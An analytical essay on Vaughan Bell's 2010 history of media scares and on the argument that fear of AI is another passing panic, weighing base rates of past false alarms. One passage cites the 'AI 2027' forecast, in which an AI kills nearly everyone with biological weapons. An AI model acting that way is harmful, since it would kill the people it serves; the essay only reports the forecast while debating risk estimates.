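# Vaughan Bell's "Don't Touch That Dial!" and the argument that fear of AI is another media panic

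## Bell's 2010 essay and what its sources say

"Don't Touch That Dial!" is a short history of fears about new media, from writing in ancient Athens to Facebook. Vaughan Bell, a clinical psychologist at King's College London, published it in the online magazine Slate in February 2010. Bell argues that people have greeted each new way of storing or spreading information with similar warnings about damage to the mind, especially in children, and that later generations have found those warnings odd while issuing similar ones. Writers on technology now use histories of this kind to argue that fear of artificial intelligence (AI) is one more panic that will pass. Bell did not make that argument himself, as his essay predates the current debate about AI and does not mention it. Parts of his history are wrong, which matters for any argument about AI that relies on it.

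The essay's subtitle is "A History of Media Technology Scares, from the Printing Press to Facebook". Bell introduced it on 15 February in a Mind Hacks blog post, *Information scares and the media* (2010). The next day the Technology Liberation Front (2010), a blog that opposes political control of the internet, recommended it. Bell also discussed the essay that week with Brooke Gladstone on the American radio programme On the Media. In the post and the interview, he adds details to several of the cases and gives a figure for the harm done by the internet.

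### Moral panic and media panic

Bell writes of scares, fears and worries, never of panics. Scholars have two terms for such episodes. One is "moral panic", a surge of public alarm about a group, practice or thing that is out of proportion to the threat it poses. *Folk Devils and Moral Panics*, by the sociologist Stanley Cohen (1972), developed the idea from the British reaction to the Mods and Rockers, two youth groups whose seaside disturbances were widely reported in the 1960s. In Cohen's account, the mass media stereotype a condition or group and present it as a threat to society's values. Editors, bishops and politicians take moral positions, and accredited experts offer diagnoses and remedies. The condition then disappears, sinks from view, or gets worse and becomes more visible. Cohen's definition therefore allows for a problem that continues after the alarm has faded.

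The Danish media scholar Kirsten Drotner coined the term "media panic" for a moral panic about a new medium, usually about its effects on the young. A chapter in *Moral Panics, Social Fears, and the Media* treats her model as an adaptation of Cohen's. In her model, newspapers and broadcasters start the discussion and spread it, people judge the new medium either good or bad with little in between, and those who speak loudest about children often have a professional or political stake. Buckingham and Jensen (2012), in *Beyond 'Media Panics'*, object that it is too simple to call every critical debate about children and media a media panic.

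Both terms describe a reaction to a danger, so anyone applying them has to estimate the size of the danger separately. In a later introduction to the book, Cohen wrote that calling something a moral panic does not imply that it is unreal or that the public is deluded, only that people have exaggerated its extent or importance, either in itself or compared with more serious problems. In *On the concept of moral panic*, the sociologist David Garland (2008) lists the five marks given in the standard textbook (concern, hostility, consensus, disproportion and volatility). An observer can identify four of these from newspapers and speeches, but judging disproportion requires evidence about the danger itself. Garland notes that disputes about disproportion are hard to settle because people are often trying to measure a potential threat and not just conduct that has already occurred.

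An estimate of the threat can show that a fear is exaggerated or that it is justified. Garland recounts how Philip Jenkins, who had written several books on moral panics, set out to debunk the fear of child pornography on the web, but his own investigation convinced him that there was a substantial amount of it and that the public had neglected the problem. Alarm about child abuse in Britain concerned both satanic ritual abuse, which seems to have been pure fantasy, and the real neglect and violence that children suffered in ordinary homes.

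### Socrates and Gessner

Bell's earliest case is Socrates, who warned that writing would "create forgetfulness in the learners' souls". In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates attributes this line to an Egyptian king who is turning down a god's offer of the alphabet. Bell adds a second warning, that children cannot tell fantasy from reality and so should hear only wholesome allegories. This warning fits the theme badly because it concerns which stories children should hear, and storytelling was not a new medium in the fifth century BC.

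Bell opens the essay with a riddle about Conrad Gessner. A respected Swiss scientist warns that the modern world is overwhelming people with data, yet he never used e-mail, because he died in 1565. According to Bell, Gessner considered this overabundance "confusing and harmful" to the mind and developed "anxieties over psychological strain" while compiling an index of every available book. On the radio, Bell went further, saying that Gessner was "absolutely outraged" and called on kings and princes to regulate the book trade.

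Gessner's words appear in the dedicatory letter of the *Bibliotheca universalis* (1545), a catalogue of books in Latin, Greek and Hebrew. Sergeev's *Julian the Apostate in the Guise of Marcus Aurelius* (2024) prints the passage in Latin and English. Gessner is answering critics who might ask why he listed minor and "barbaric" (meaning medieval) authors. He asks how someone might prune "confusa et noxia illa librorum multitudo", that confusing and harmful multitude of books, and choose the best and most reliable volumes in each discipline, as the emperor Justinian had done for law. He wants to keep what is good in the barbarous writers and set the rest aside, expose authors who steal from others, and strike out what they repeat a thousand times. He also asks how to restrain the urge to write rashly, which would otherwise never end. He leaves scholars to deliberate on these questions and kings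 and princes to carry out the work. He says he has led all the books out as if onto a field, so that others can choose.

"Confusing and harmful" is a fair translation, but Bell added "to the mind" and the idea of psychological strain. Gessner is writing about the state of learning, and he complains that good books are hard to find among bad, derivative and repetitive ones. Bell's remark about the book trade is slightly better supported, since a king might well be the person to curb rash writing, though Gessner's complaint there is about authors, not printers or booksellers.

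Gessner wasn't hostile to books in quantity, either. In the same letter he cites Pliny's saying that no book is so bad that no part of it is useful. He also quotes a line about a lifelong passion for acquiring books and credits it to Marcus Aurelius. Sergeev traces the line to a letter by the Roman emperor Julian the Apostate, and thinks Gessner misattributed it deliberately to avoid reproach for quoting an enemy of Christianity. In that letter Julian orders his officials to save even the Christian books he despised, in case useful ones perished with them, and Gessner took the same view of bad literature.

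The historian Ann Blair (2017) writes in *Humanism and Printing in the Work of Conrad Gessner* that Gessner hailed printing, together with libraries, as crucial to passing learning on to the distant future. Gessner was city physician in Zurich and earned extra money from publishing. He made enthusiastic use of print to ask readers across Europe for contributions to his projects, advertise books he had not yet finished, and work out his ideas over several versions.

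Bell also suggests that Gessner "might have been the first" to raise the alarm about information overload, but others had done so much earlier. Blair (2003), in *Reading Strategies for Coping With Information Overload ca. 1550-1700*, points out that Seneca mocked people who collected more books than they could read, and that Vincent of Beauvais, introducing an encyclopedia in 1255, some two centuries before Gutenberg, complained of the multitude of books, the shortness of time and the slipperiness of memory. These examples support Bell's claim that such worries are "as old as information itself". They also weaken his argument, because a complaint that predates the printing press cannot have begun as a reaction to it, although print surely made it more pressing.

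The abundance of books was real. By Blair's account, a typical French royal magistrate of the late fifteenth century owned about sixty books, Montaigne had about a thousand a hundred years later, and Montesquieu had over three thousand in the early eighteenth century. Scholars responded with indexes, dictionaries, book reviews and bibliographies, including Gessner's catalogue. Some later complaints were extreme. Adrien Baillet feared in 1685 that the flood of books would bring back the barbarism that followed the fall of Rome, but even he offered a remedy, a nine-volume guide to what scholars had said about which authors. Gessner's preface is one scholar's description of a practical problem, and it introduces a tool for dealing with it. It would be a stretch to call that a surge of public alarm, let alone a disproportionate one.

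### From newspapers to the internet

Bell writes that the eighteenth-century French statesman Malesherbes "railed against" the fashion for reading the news, arguing that newspapers isolated their readers and drew them away from the uplifting group practice of hearing the news from the pulpit. On the radio, Bell added that Malesherbes pictured newspaper readers sitting in "a sullen silence". Everything but that last phrase is paraphrase, and Bell's handling of Gessner is a reason to trust his paraphrases less than his quotations. If Bell describes Malesherbes's view accurately, the worry was about sociability and religion, not memory or attention.

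A century later, critics were warning about schools. Bell quotes an 1883 article in the *Sanitarian*, a weekly medical journal, whose author held that schools "exhaust the children's brains and nervous systems" with too many subjects and ruin their bodies by long confinement. Doctors of the period considered excessive study a leading cause of madness, and Bell gives *A Treatise on Insanity*, by the British psychiatrist Prichard, as an example. In the Mind Hacks post, he calls the dispute over compulsory schooling his favourite part of the history and observes that medicine has since reversed its position, so that a child who cannot concentrate on schoolwork may now receive a diagnosis. But a school is an institution that takes up most of a child's day, and a complaint about long hours indoors is not obviously a complaint about a medium.

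The pattern is much clearer with radio. In 1936 the *Gramophone*, a music magazine, reported that children had begun dividing their attention between dull homework and "the compelling excitement of the loudspeaker". Critics accused the wireless of keeping children from reading and lowering their performance at school, and Bell remarked in the interview that they also blamed it for lost sleep. These critics were defending reading and schoolwork, which earlier critics had thought dangerous. Bell cites the media historian Ellen Wartella, who found that opponents of television in turn worried that it would hurt radio, along with conversation, reading and family life.

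Bell's last examples come from the press of his own day. CNN ran a headline saying that e-mail damaged IQ more than cannabis did. The *Telegraph* warned that social networks might weaken their users' morals, and the *Daily Mail* linked Facebook to a higher risk of cancer.

### What Bell claims

Bell's best-known claim is that the same fears keep returning, "with little having changed except the label". *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, by the psychologist Amy Orben, also describes widespread concern about novels, radios and smartphones in turn. In Bell's own list, though, the feared harms vary a good deal: weak memory, disorder in scholarship, loneliness, nervous exhaustion, distraction, vulgar taste and cancer. From radio onwards the fears are very similar, nearly always that a new device will distract the young from things their elders now approve of. Earlier fears resemble these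 only when paraphrased loosely. The twentieth-century examples are enough to show that people often object to new media on familiar grounds, but the pattern does not go back unbroken "to the birth of literacy itself", as Bell says it does.

Bell also complains that journalists write about digital technology and the mind while ignoring the people who study it. He objects that three long articles from serious newspapers and magazines, including Nicholas Carr's "Is Google Making Us Stupid?" in the *Atlantic*, don't mention a single study of how digital technology affects the mind or brain. The articles rely on anecdotes from people who feel they can no longer concentrate, and on scientists in neighbouring fields. Bell compares this to covering the war in Afghanistan by interviewing the man in the kebab shop, who is from Turkey. He is harsher about the tabloid headlines, writing in the essay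 that "not a single shred of evidence" underlies them. On the radio he made the weaker claim that no "serious science" did.

The complaint may well be fair, but it only affects how much to trust the articles. A reporter with no evidence can still be right that the internet is harmful. Orben's account also complicates the contrast between an alarmist press and scientists who already have the answer. She says that panics prompt large investments in research, much of which proves inefficient and ineffective.

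Bell's remaining claim is that researchers had studied whether the internet causes mental problems and had found no consistent evidence that it does. This would settle the matter if it were true. He adds that users of social networking sites tended to have better social lives offline, and that people who played computer games took in and reacted to information better than those who did not, with no loss of accuracy.

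He then makes two qualifications. The first is that heavy television viewing does appear to damage health and the ability to concentrate. In the blog post and the interview, he also mentions growing evidence of slower cognitive development in very young children who watch a lot of it. The second is that not all media technologies are harmless, and that there is "an important debate to be had" about their effects on body and mind. So by his own account, one of the technologies in Bell's list of scares did some harm. His evidence is about health and attention, though, whereas the opponents in Wartella's summary were worried about conversation and culture.

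Bell thinks the press lost interest in television because scares need to be novel. If that is right, newspaper alarm is a poor guide to danger, too high for new technologies and too low for old ones. He closes with Douglas Adams's joke that whatever exists when we are born seems normal, whatever arrives before we turn 35 is exciting, and whatever comes later is suspect. Bell told Gladstone that he expected to be tutting at his own children's habits by the age of 40.

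### The internet and well-being

To support his claim about the internet, Bell said on the radio that researchers in Taiwan had combined all the studies of internet use and psychological well-being and found a change in well-being of "less than 0.1 percent". He concluded that "these things really aren't doing us any damage".

Bell was almost certainly referring to Chiungjung Huang's 2010 meta-analysis, *Internet use and psychological well-being*, which combined the results of 40 studies with 21,258 participants, covering depression, loneliness, self-esteem and life satisfaction. The average correlation between internet use and well-being was −0.0504 assuming that every study estimated the same true value, and −0.0385 allowing the true value to differ between studies. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and squaring one gives the share of variation that the two measures have in common, here about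 0.25 percent and 0.15 percent. Bell's figure is too low on either calculation. He may have noted, correctly, that the correlation was below 0.1 and later added "percent" by mistake.

Bell's numerical slip matters less than how he interpreted the result. Huang described it as a "small detrimental effect", and Bell presented it as no damage at all. Neither description is quite justified, because correlations of this kind cannot distinguish harm done by the internet from a tendency of lonely or depressed people to spend more time online. Huang also checked whether the type of use, the measure of well-being, or the participants' age or gender explained why the studies disagreed, and none of them did. So even with an average near zero, some people may fare noticeably worse than others for reasons the studies did not capture.

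Later results have mostly stayed in the same range. Huang's 2017 paper, *Time Spent on Social Network Sites and Psychological Well-Being*, pooled 61 studies and found an average correlation of −0.07 between time on the sites and well-being, with figures close to zero for self-esteem and life satisfaction. Oxford researchers then compared the spread of the internet and mobile broadband in 168 countries with survey answers from 2.4 million people between 2005 and 2022. Oxford Sparks reported the result under the title *No ‘smoking gun’ mental health harm from internet*. National averages are an imprecise way to study this question, and the researchers complained that technology companies do not share their detailed records of individual use. In 2024, the Oxford psychologist Andrew Przybylski and a colleague found that internet users tended to report higher well-being. The statistician Kevin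 McConway told MDedge that this cast serious doubt on the idea that the internet is bad for everyone, but warned that other factors could explain the link and that experts had not properly validated the measures of well-being.

This suggests that the essay's wording, "no consistent evidence", was a better summary than the one Bell gave on air, though it doesn't show that the internet is harmless to every user. More recent research has also examined a narrower group, young people whose internet use is already a problem. *The Association Between Internet Addiction and Adolescents’ Mental Health*, a meta-analysis from January 2025, pools correlations between internet addiction and depression, anxiety, self-esteem and suicidal behaviour in adolescents. We can't use those correlations to estimate the effect of ordinary use, or use an average over ordinary users to judge how the smaller group is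 doing.

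## How past media panics are used to argue against fears about AI

Bell's essay became part of a political argument almost at once. The Technology Liberation Front, which had been publishing essays on "techno-panics", presented his history as further support for them in a post of 16 February 2010. The post gives most weight to his complaint about journalists who ignore research, and quotes it at length. The quotation stops just before Bell's qualifications, so its readers do not learn that he thought heavy television viewing did some damage. In 2010 the argument was about the web, against critics such as Nicholas Carr and Jaron Lanier. After ChatGPT came out in late 2022, other writers began to make a similar case about AI, several using a newer collection of old scares.

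### Pessimists Archive and Andreessen

Pessimists Archive, a website and newsletter founded by the writer and technologist Louis Anslow, collects newspaper clippings about the supposed dangers of bicycles, elevators, radio and much else. The site calls looking back at old fears the "best antidote to fear of the new", and says that doing so allows a rational debate, free of moral panic and "incumbent protectionism" (the efforts of established businesses to keep competitors out). It openly argues a case, and its backers support it "in the name of encouraging and defending technological progress".

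The newsletter prints endorsements from well-known people. The computer scientist Andrew Ng praised the site for documenting alarm over "many beneficial innovations" and wondered whether it would one day feature today's statements about human extinction from AI. The psychologist Steven Pinker called it "invaluable" for putting moral panics about technology in perspective. A third endorsement comes from a June 2023 essay by Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI companies.

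In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) writes that every new technology that matters, from electric lighting to the internet, has set off a moral panic, which he calls "a social contagion". He credits Pessimists Archive with making the pattern "vividly clear" and adds that the present panic is not the first about AI. According to *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* (Shin, 2023), Andreessen wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington.

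Andreessen then concedes that "many new technologies have led to bad outcomes", often the same technologies that did a great deal of good, and that a moral panic therefore doesn't show there is nothing to worry about. People who quote him often leave this out. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2023) quotes, he says a panic takes "what may be a legitimate concern" and inflates it into hysteria. This is close to Cohen's view that a moral panic can be about something real. Andreessen therefore needs separate evidence about AI to show that it is harmless, and most of his essay tries to answer particular fears one at a time.

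Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, likened fears of AI to old fears of coffee. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote a reply, and a teacher commenting on it at Astral Codex Ten recognised the argument from work. Whenever the teacher says that children today are not all right, someone quotes Plato on the children of his day, as if an ancient worry proved the present one unfounded.

In *AI alarmism is all too human*, Pitcher (2026), an Anglican priest and former journalist, recalls two earlier scares about computers. One was about SATAN, a 1990s program for analysing computer networks, which people expected to cause fraud and chaos in financial markets. The other, which he worked on in the British Cabinet Office, was about the "Millennium Bug", a fault in how computers stored dates that people expected to crash aircraft at midnight on 31 December 1999. But he says that nothing happened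 "because we were on top of it", and that SATAN did no harm because it was a controlled tool. If he is right, people kept the danger under control in both cases, so the examples give little support to ignoring a warning.

### Failed predictions of doom

Most of the clippings concern things like novels and bicycles, which nobody seriously expected to kill everyone. To argue against fears of extinction, writers instead cite failed predictions of catastrophe. *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (McKenzie, 2023), a guest post in the archive's newsletter, compares Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone on Earth, with the biologist Paul Ehrlich. Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) predicted famines on a huge scale. McKenzie writes that they never came because agricultural efficiency tripled while the population doubled.

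Besides citing Ehrlich, McKenzie makes two arguments about AI itself, and their strength does not depend on the Ehrlich example. Yudkowsky has compared humans fighting a rogue AI to a ten-year-old playing chess against a top chess program. McKenzie answers that chess is a poor model of the world, because the game is bounded and so easy to simulate that a program can play itself millions of times. He also objects that Yudkowsky assumes intelligence has no diminishing returns.

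In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist John Mueller (2026) compares the claim that AI has a 10 percent chance of wiping out humanity within a decade with a century of predictions about war. After the First World War, a British prime minister said that the next one would wipe out European civilisation. H. G. Wells thought that "the end of everything we call life" was near, and in 1979 Hans Morgenthau thought the world was moving inevitably towards a strategic nuclear war. The Second World War did not wipe out European civilisation, but it killed tens of millions of people.

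Pinker used a similar list in an essay adapted from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, placing overpopulation, resource shortages, pollution and nuclear war before nanobots and robots that enslave people. He continues the dispute in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), which begins with a forecast called "AI 2027". In one of the forecast's endings, an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Just Tech's *The AI Apocalypse* goes further back, citing a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted dates for the end of the world. Most of those predictions come from Judaism, Christianity and Islam. We can learn something about people's appetite for prophecy from their failure, but very little about machines.

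Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) treats the same material more carefully. After listing nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming, it concludes that "the demand for techno-apocalypses is much greater than the supply". It also says that people should evaluate the reasoning behind each prediction of doom separately from the trend.

Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* describes an earlier alarm about AI itself, raised by Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals. In a newspaper article he drafted in 1949, Wiener predicted factories almost without employees, and machines that would do what we ask "and not what we ought to ask them to do". In a speech ten years later, he recalled that the novelist Samuel Butler had predicted in the 1860s that machines would come to rule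 over people. Wiener said that this had not happened, but that machines had since advanced a great deal. The newsletter says that Wiener's prophecies failed too, and adds ironically, "but this time - like last time - it is different".

That is a fair criticism of anyone who thought in 1960 that the danger was close. But Wiener mainly warned that the catastrophe would come nearer *if* machines became more efficient and worked at a higher and higher psychological level. The machines of the following decades were nowhere near that level, so the absence of a catastrophe in those years did not test his warning.

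### Two accounts of the panic cycle

The fullest attempt to turn the history into policy advice is by Grady and Castro, in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, a report that the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, published in May 2023. They describe a "Tech Panic Cycle" with four stages:

- **Trusting Beginnings:** few people outside the field know the new tool, and fears are low until critics notice it.
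- **Rising Panic:** politicians, threatened industries and journalists spread the fears, which become more and more outlandish.
- **Deflating Fears:** the public takes up the tool, finds it useful and stops believing the critics.
- **Moving On:** people ridicule the old fears, and the critics turn to something newer.

Grady and Castro apply the cycle to printed books, recorded sound and film. In 1884 the *Boston Globe* reported on two 14-year-old boys who had left home after reading dime novels. Newspapers in the 1920s blamed jazz for suicide and murder, and a Heidelberg physician thought it caused tooth decay. Grady and Castro place generative AI, which produces text, images or music on request, in the stage of rising panic. They say lawmakers should pause any new rules aimed directly at it until the cycle's final stage.

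The dates they give make this advice hard to follow. For printed books, the first stage includes a fifteenth-century abbot who defended copying by hand. The panic begins around 1817, peaks between 1863 and 1897, and ends by about 1952. For film, the whole cycle takes about forty years. A legislator who agreed to wait for the last stage would not know whether that meant a few years or several generations.

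The end of a panic is also difficult to use as the signal to act, because people may stop worrying if the danger was imaginary, if someone dealt with it, or if they got used to it. Grady and Castro partly accept this, writing that the point "is not that all concerns are invalid" and that society and markets often adapted in ways that reduced the risks. In their account of recorded sound, the American musicians' union banned its members from making records in 1942 and gave up the ban in return for royalties, so the musicians' fear for their income faded partly because they had won some of it back.

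Governments also intervened in earlier panics. Grady and Castro say that policymakers "were unlikely to do much" to restrict the new tools, but their own chapter on film contradicts this. A Danish minister instructed the police about offensive pictures in 1907, Birmingham and Kent banned *Scarface* in 1932, and in the 1980s Parliament made it illegal to supply videos that the British film classification board had not approved. Film survived, but because lawmakers intervened, its history can't show what happens when they leave a new medium alone.

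Orben (2020) describes a similar but distinct cycle with four stages. In the first, panic creation, people become worried about a new technology and the worry spreads. In the second, political outsourcing, politicians under pressure to respond pass the question to scientists. In the third, the scientists reinvent the wheel, starting again with basic questions because they have no theory to carry over from research on the previous technology. In the last, no progress and a new panic, another technology arrives before research on the old one has produced a usable answer. The Association for Psychological Science's *Technology in Context* compares this cycle to rolling a rock up a hill, and traces the worries back to the eighteenth century, when people feared that "reading addiction" would lead the young to copy risky behaviour in novels.

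In Grady and Castro's cycle, panic ends because the public learns that the fears were exaggerated, whereas in Orben's it can end without anyone having learned much. In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, Orben complains that evidence arrives too late to guide policy, which delays the measures needed to make sure technologies benefit society. She also blames her own field. In a passage quoted in *Psychology needs to get tired of winning*, she asks psychologists to consider whether their work brings "a net benefit to society and academia". None of this shows that the fears were groundless. If Orben is right, the fading of an old panic is poor evidence that the technology was safe, and waiting for the panic to pass would worsen the delay she complains about.

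### The argument in premises

These writers share what can be called the argument from past panics, the inference that because earlier fears of new technology proved false, present fears of AI are probably false too. They seldom set it out in full. It needs three premises:

1. Most past alarms about new technology were false.
2. Alarm about AI belongs to the same class.
3. No specific evidence about AI outweighs that record.

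So the alarm about AI is probably false.

A false alarm here is a warning about a harm that did not happen or was far smaller than predicted. Premise 1 is therefore about a base rate, the share of warnings that are false alarms. Grady and Castro, Andreessen and McKenzie give examples of false alarms but do not estimate how common they are. Examples can show that false alarms happen, even often, without showing that they outnumber true ones.

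Premise 2 concerns the reference class, the set of past cases with which we compare a new one to estimate its outcome. The class varies from writer to writer. Grady and Castro use creative media, Andreessen uses every important technology, and McKenzie and Mueller use famine and war. Grady and Castro defend their choice under the heading "This Time Is Not Different". They point out that the technology critic Tristan Harris once said nobody had been upset by bicycles, when newspapers had in fact claimed that bicycles drove people insane. It is fair to distrust people who call a technology unprecedented without knowing the precedents, but Harris's mistake doesn't show that AI is like the bicycle.

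An example with invented numbers shows what premise 3 adds. Suppose that nine in ten past alarms were false and that the alarm about AI is of the same kind. Before looking at AI itself, we would give the alarm a one in ten chance of being true. If we then found evidence four times as likely to turn up if the danger is real as if it isn't, the odds would rise from 1:9 to 4:9, a chance of about 31 percent. With evidence twenty times as likely, the chance would be about 69 percent. So even if most past alarms were false, that record only gives a starting point, and someone who accepts premises 1 and 2 still has to look at the evidence about AI.

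Grady and Castro do examine some specific claims about AI. They correct a false claim that Microsoft had trained a speech tool by secretly listening to people's meetings, and a headline that changed "80 percent of workers could have at least 10 percent of their tasks affected" to 80 percent of jobs. These corrections are useful, but they address weak versions of the fears. Other parts of their case relied on the limits of early 2023 systems, which they said could only "parrot" existing text, and such arguments go out of date as the systems improve. They also say the comparison between AI and nuclear war will not prove valid, "at least not anytime soon", but this is a forecast about AI that can't be derived from the history of dime novels.

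### Alarm that would arise anyway

In a second version of the argument, alarm about new technology has psychological and political causes that operate whether or not the danger is real. If this is right, we should expect people to fear AI even if it were perfectly safe. This version does not depend on how past fears turned out.

The psychological part of the argument is about age and familiarity, as in the Douglas Adams joke that Bell quotes. *What I didn’t grow up with is dangerous* reports that personal experience with a new technology or social change reduces the belief that it corrupts the young. The paper connects this with a belief, at least as old as the fifth century BC, that the young are in decline. People who already believe this and want something to blame have an obvious candidate in a recent invention. The paper also lists Gessner among those who complained about the printing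 press, but it cites him second-hand and dates the complaint twenty years too late. The mistake doesn't affect the psychological findings, but it shows how errors can spread when these historical examples are repeated second-hand. McKenzie suggests, more speculatively, that evolution has disposed people to see impending doom where there is none.

Anslow's recent interviews focus on the political part of the argument. Audible's *Why the AI Panic is a Lie (And It's a Good Thing)* summarises his view that hysteria over AI "isn't about safety - it's about power". He names "Seven Deadly Cynics", groups including politicians and protectionists that have tried to ban things such as coffee and the Walkman. Another episode listed on Audible describes the panic as a predictable pattern, driven by elites whenever a technology threatens the status quo. Grady and Castro likewise blame elitism, threatened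 industries, professional critics and the news media. Pitcher suspects that AI companies put out scare stories to attract attention and investment.

Anslow does not dismiss every worry about AI. In *New Podcast*, McBride, a co-founder of the Rational Optimist Society, advertises an interview with him about "the only AI fear worth serious consideration", but does not name the fear. Anslow has also written that the American government's mistakes over fake photographs in 1912 could help us decide how to regulate images manipulated with AI. His opinion pieces are much less sympathetic to such worries, including one from March 2024 headlined "The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington".

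If the second version is right, and people become alarmed about harmless and harmful technologies equally often, then an alarm shouldn't change our estimate of the danger. The causes of an alarm can explain why a newspaper prints it, but they don't show that an argument is wrong or an experiment is flawed. Someone who warns about AI out of self-interest, or because he is over 35, may still have good evidence.

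### What people conclude

People draw three different conclusions from this history, often in the same article. One is that the danger isn't real, as McKenzie says outright when he writes that "Judgement Day isn't coming". That conclusion needs all three premises, and even together they show only that the alarm is probably false, which is a weaker claim than his. A one in ten chance that an alarm is true matters a great deal when the alarm is about everyone's death, though it may not matter much when the alarm is about tooth decay.

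A more modest conclusion is that public alarm is weak evidence of danger. Given what Andreessen concedes, his argument supports at most this conclusion, and Palladium's advice to judge each prediction separately fits it well. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* similarly suggests that some present concerns about AI may fade, as earlier worries about portable cameras did. The second version of the argument is enough to support this conclusion, but it doesn't settle how large the danger is. For example, people mind being photographed in the street less than they once did, but this doesn't tell us how much privacy they lost.

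The most important practical conclusion is that regulation should wait. Grady and Castro argue for this directly, and a16z's *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023) says that open markets, rather than regulation, should shape the future of AI. Whether waiting is better depends on what would be lost by acting and by waiting, and neither version of the argument includes an estimate of this. McKenzie, who has the best historical examples, blames the overpopulation scare for forced sterilisation in India and the one-child policy in China, and argues that halting AI would kill people whom AI-assisted drug discovery could have saved. Responses to a false alarm can clearly do terrible harm, but the case against compulsory sterilisation does not apply to mild rules for AI, such as a duty to report accidents.

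History can also be used to predict whether opposition to AI will succeed, which is a separate question from whether it is justified. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* argues that opponents of new technology rarely stop it, citing several cases that also appear in Bell's essay, including Socrates, Malesherbes and children's radio. It counts the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, among those who failed, but says their grievance was real because productivity and profits rose for about three decades before the 1840s while wages and living standards did not.

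## Whether past alarms were mostly false

The argument from past panics assumes that most past alarms about new technology were false. Pessimists Archive holds many false alarms, but nobody can use it to estimate what share of all alarms were false, because it collects warnings that look foolish today and is unlikely to include one that turned out to be right. Adding more clippings chosen in the same way would not correct this selection bias.

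### Alexander's reply to the coffee comparison

Scott Alexander made much the same objection in 2024, in a reply to the coffee comparison on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He says people keep offering him one example of a fear that came to nothing, and seem surprised when he mentions fears that came true. He compares this to arguing that AI must be a fish because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut are fish. On a more charitable reading, the coffee example is meant to recall many others, such as the panics over marijuana and violent video games. Alexander responds that people worried too little about tobacco, lead in petrol and the painkiller OxyContin until each had hurt a great many people. He argues that anyone who appeals to the false alarms has to show that moral panics are more common than "ostrich-head-burying", and he suspects that nobody has done this and perhaps nobody could.

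Tobacco and leaded petrol were real dangers that people did not act on in time. Such cases weaken the premise that past alarms were mostly false only where someone gave a warning, even one that others dismissed, because a danger nobody noticed adds no true alarm to the count. Alexander doesn't sort his list this way, though it includes global warming, which people plainly did warn about. His examples are a stronger objection to the idea that we should discount fear in general. He says that if people are biased towards worrying too much, they may equally be biased towards ignoring whatever is frightening to think about or expensive to fix, and somebody has to find out which bias is stronger.

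Alexander also admits that his own side argues this way. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warns about the risks of AI, tells how the physicist Ernest Rutherford declared nuclear chain reactions impossible less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard discovered how to make one. Alexander had liked this story as a warning against being too sure that superintelligent AI is impossible. He now thinks it has the same form as the coffee argument, since people were right when they called perpetual motion impossible.

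How much one example should persuade us depends on how the speaker found it. Alexander imagines someone arguing that Russia will beat Ukraine because it has good tanks. If the speaker went looking for points in Russia's favour, we learn almost nothing, because he was bound to find one. If he had picked one aspect of the war at random, we would learn slightly more. A fair test of the premise that past alarms were mostly false would therefore need a list of alarms chosen without regard to how they ended.

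### Attempts at a count

The closest thing to such a test comes from Allan Mazur of Syracuse University. *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a Resources review of his 2004 book of the same name, says he took 31 public controversies about technology and health between 1948 and 1971 from Edward Lawless's 1977 book. He chose old cases so that later evidence could settle them. Mazur found 18 of the warnings valid and 13, or 42 percent, mistaken. Lawless had picked the cases because they were controversial, so the list is much fairer than a collection of famous mistakes. But it is short enough that changing three verdicts from valid to mistaken would make false alarms the majority.

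Mazur then looked for signs that could have separated the true warnings from the false ones at the time. Warnings that journalists or their sources had hyped were true about as often as the rest, but warnings from scientists doing ordinary research at a recognised institution were true more than twice as often as those from officials or citizen advocates. This is only a rule of thumb, since Rachel Carson was writing as a journalist and a citizen when she warned in *Silent Spring* that the pesticide DDT was harming wildlife.

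A larger count addresses the narrower question of how often governments regulate something that turns out to be harmless. For *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a 2013 European Environment Agency chapter, Hansen and Tickner searched for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation" and interviewed experts. They collected 88 cases that someone had called needless, then compared each with scientific reviews, starting with those by international bodies such as the World Health Organization.

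They counted a case as a "regulatory false positive" only if the authorities had suspected a risk and acted against it, and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67 percent or more) that the activity did not pose that risk. Four cases met both conditions: the American mass vaccination against swine flu in 1976, warning labels on saccharin, restrictions on irradiated food, and extra planting of corn against a blight that did much less damage than expected.

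| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| Undecided | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Risk defined too narrowly | 7 | Hair dyes and certain cancers |
| One risk traded for another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

Most of the 88 cases came from a few writers complaining about overreaction, so if anything the sample leaned towards false alarms. Yet these writers had listed acid rain, the destruction of the ozone layer and second-hand smoke, which suggests that being on a debunker's list is weak evidence that a fear was silly.

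But the count of four in 88 excludes false alarms that led to no regulation. Large studies found no link between the MMR vaccine and autism, for example, but that fear isn't counted because no government withdrew the vaccine. The fear that coffee caused pancreatic cancer isn't counted either. Pessimists Archive mostly collects alarms that led to no regulation. If all 11 of these in the table were false, and every undecided case also turned out to be false, the total would be 47 of 88, or 53 percent. The table is therefore compatible with false alarms being anything from a small minority to slightly more than half of the cases, even though critics had picked out those cases as false.

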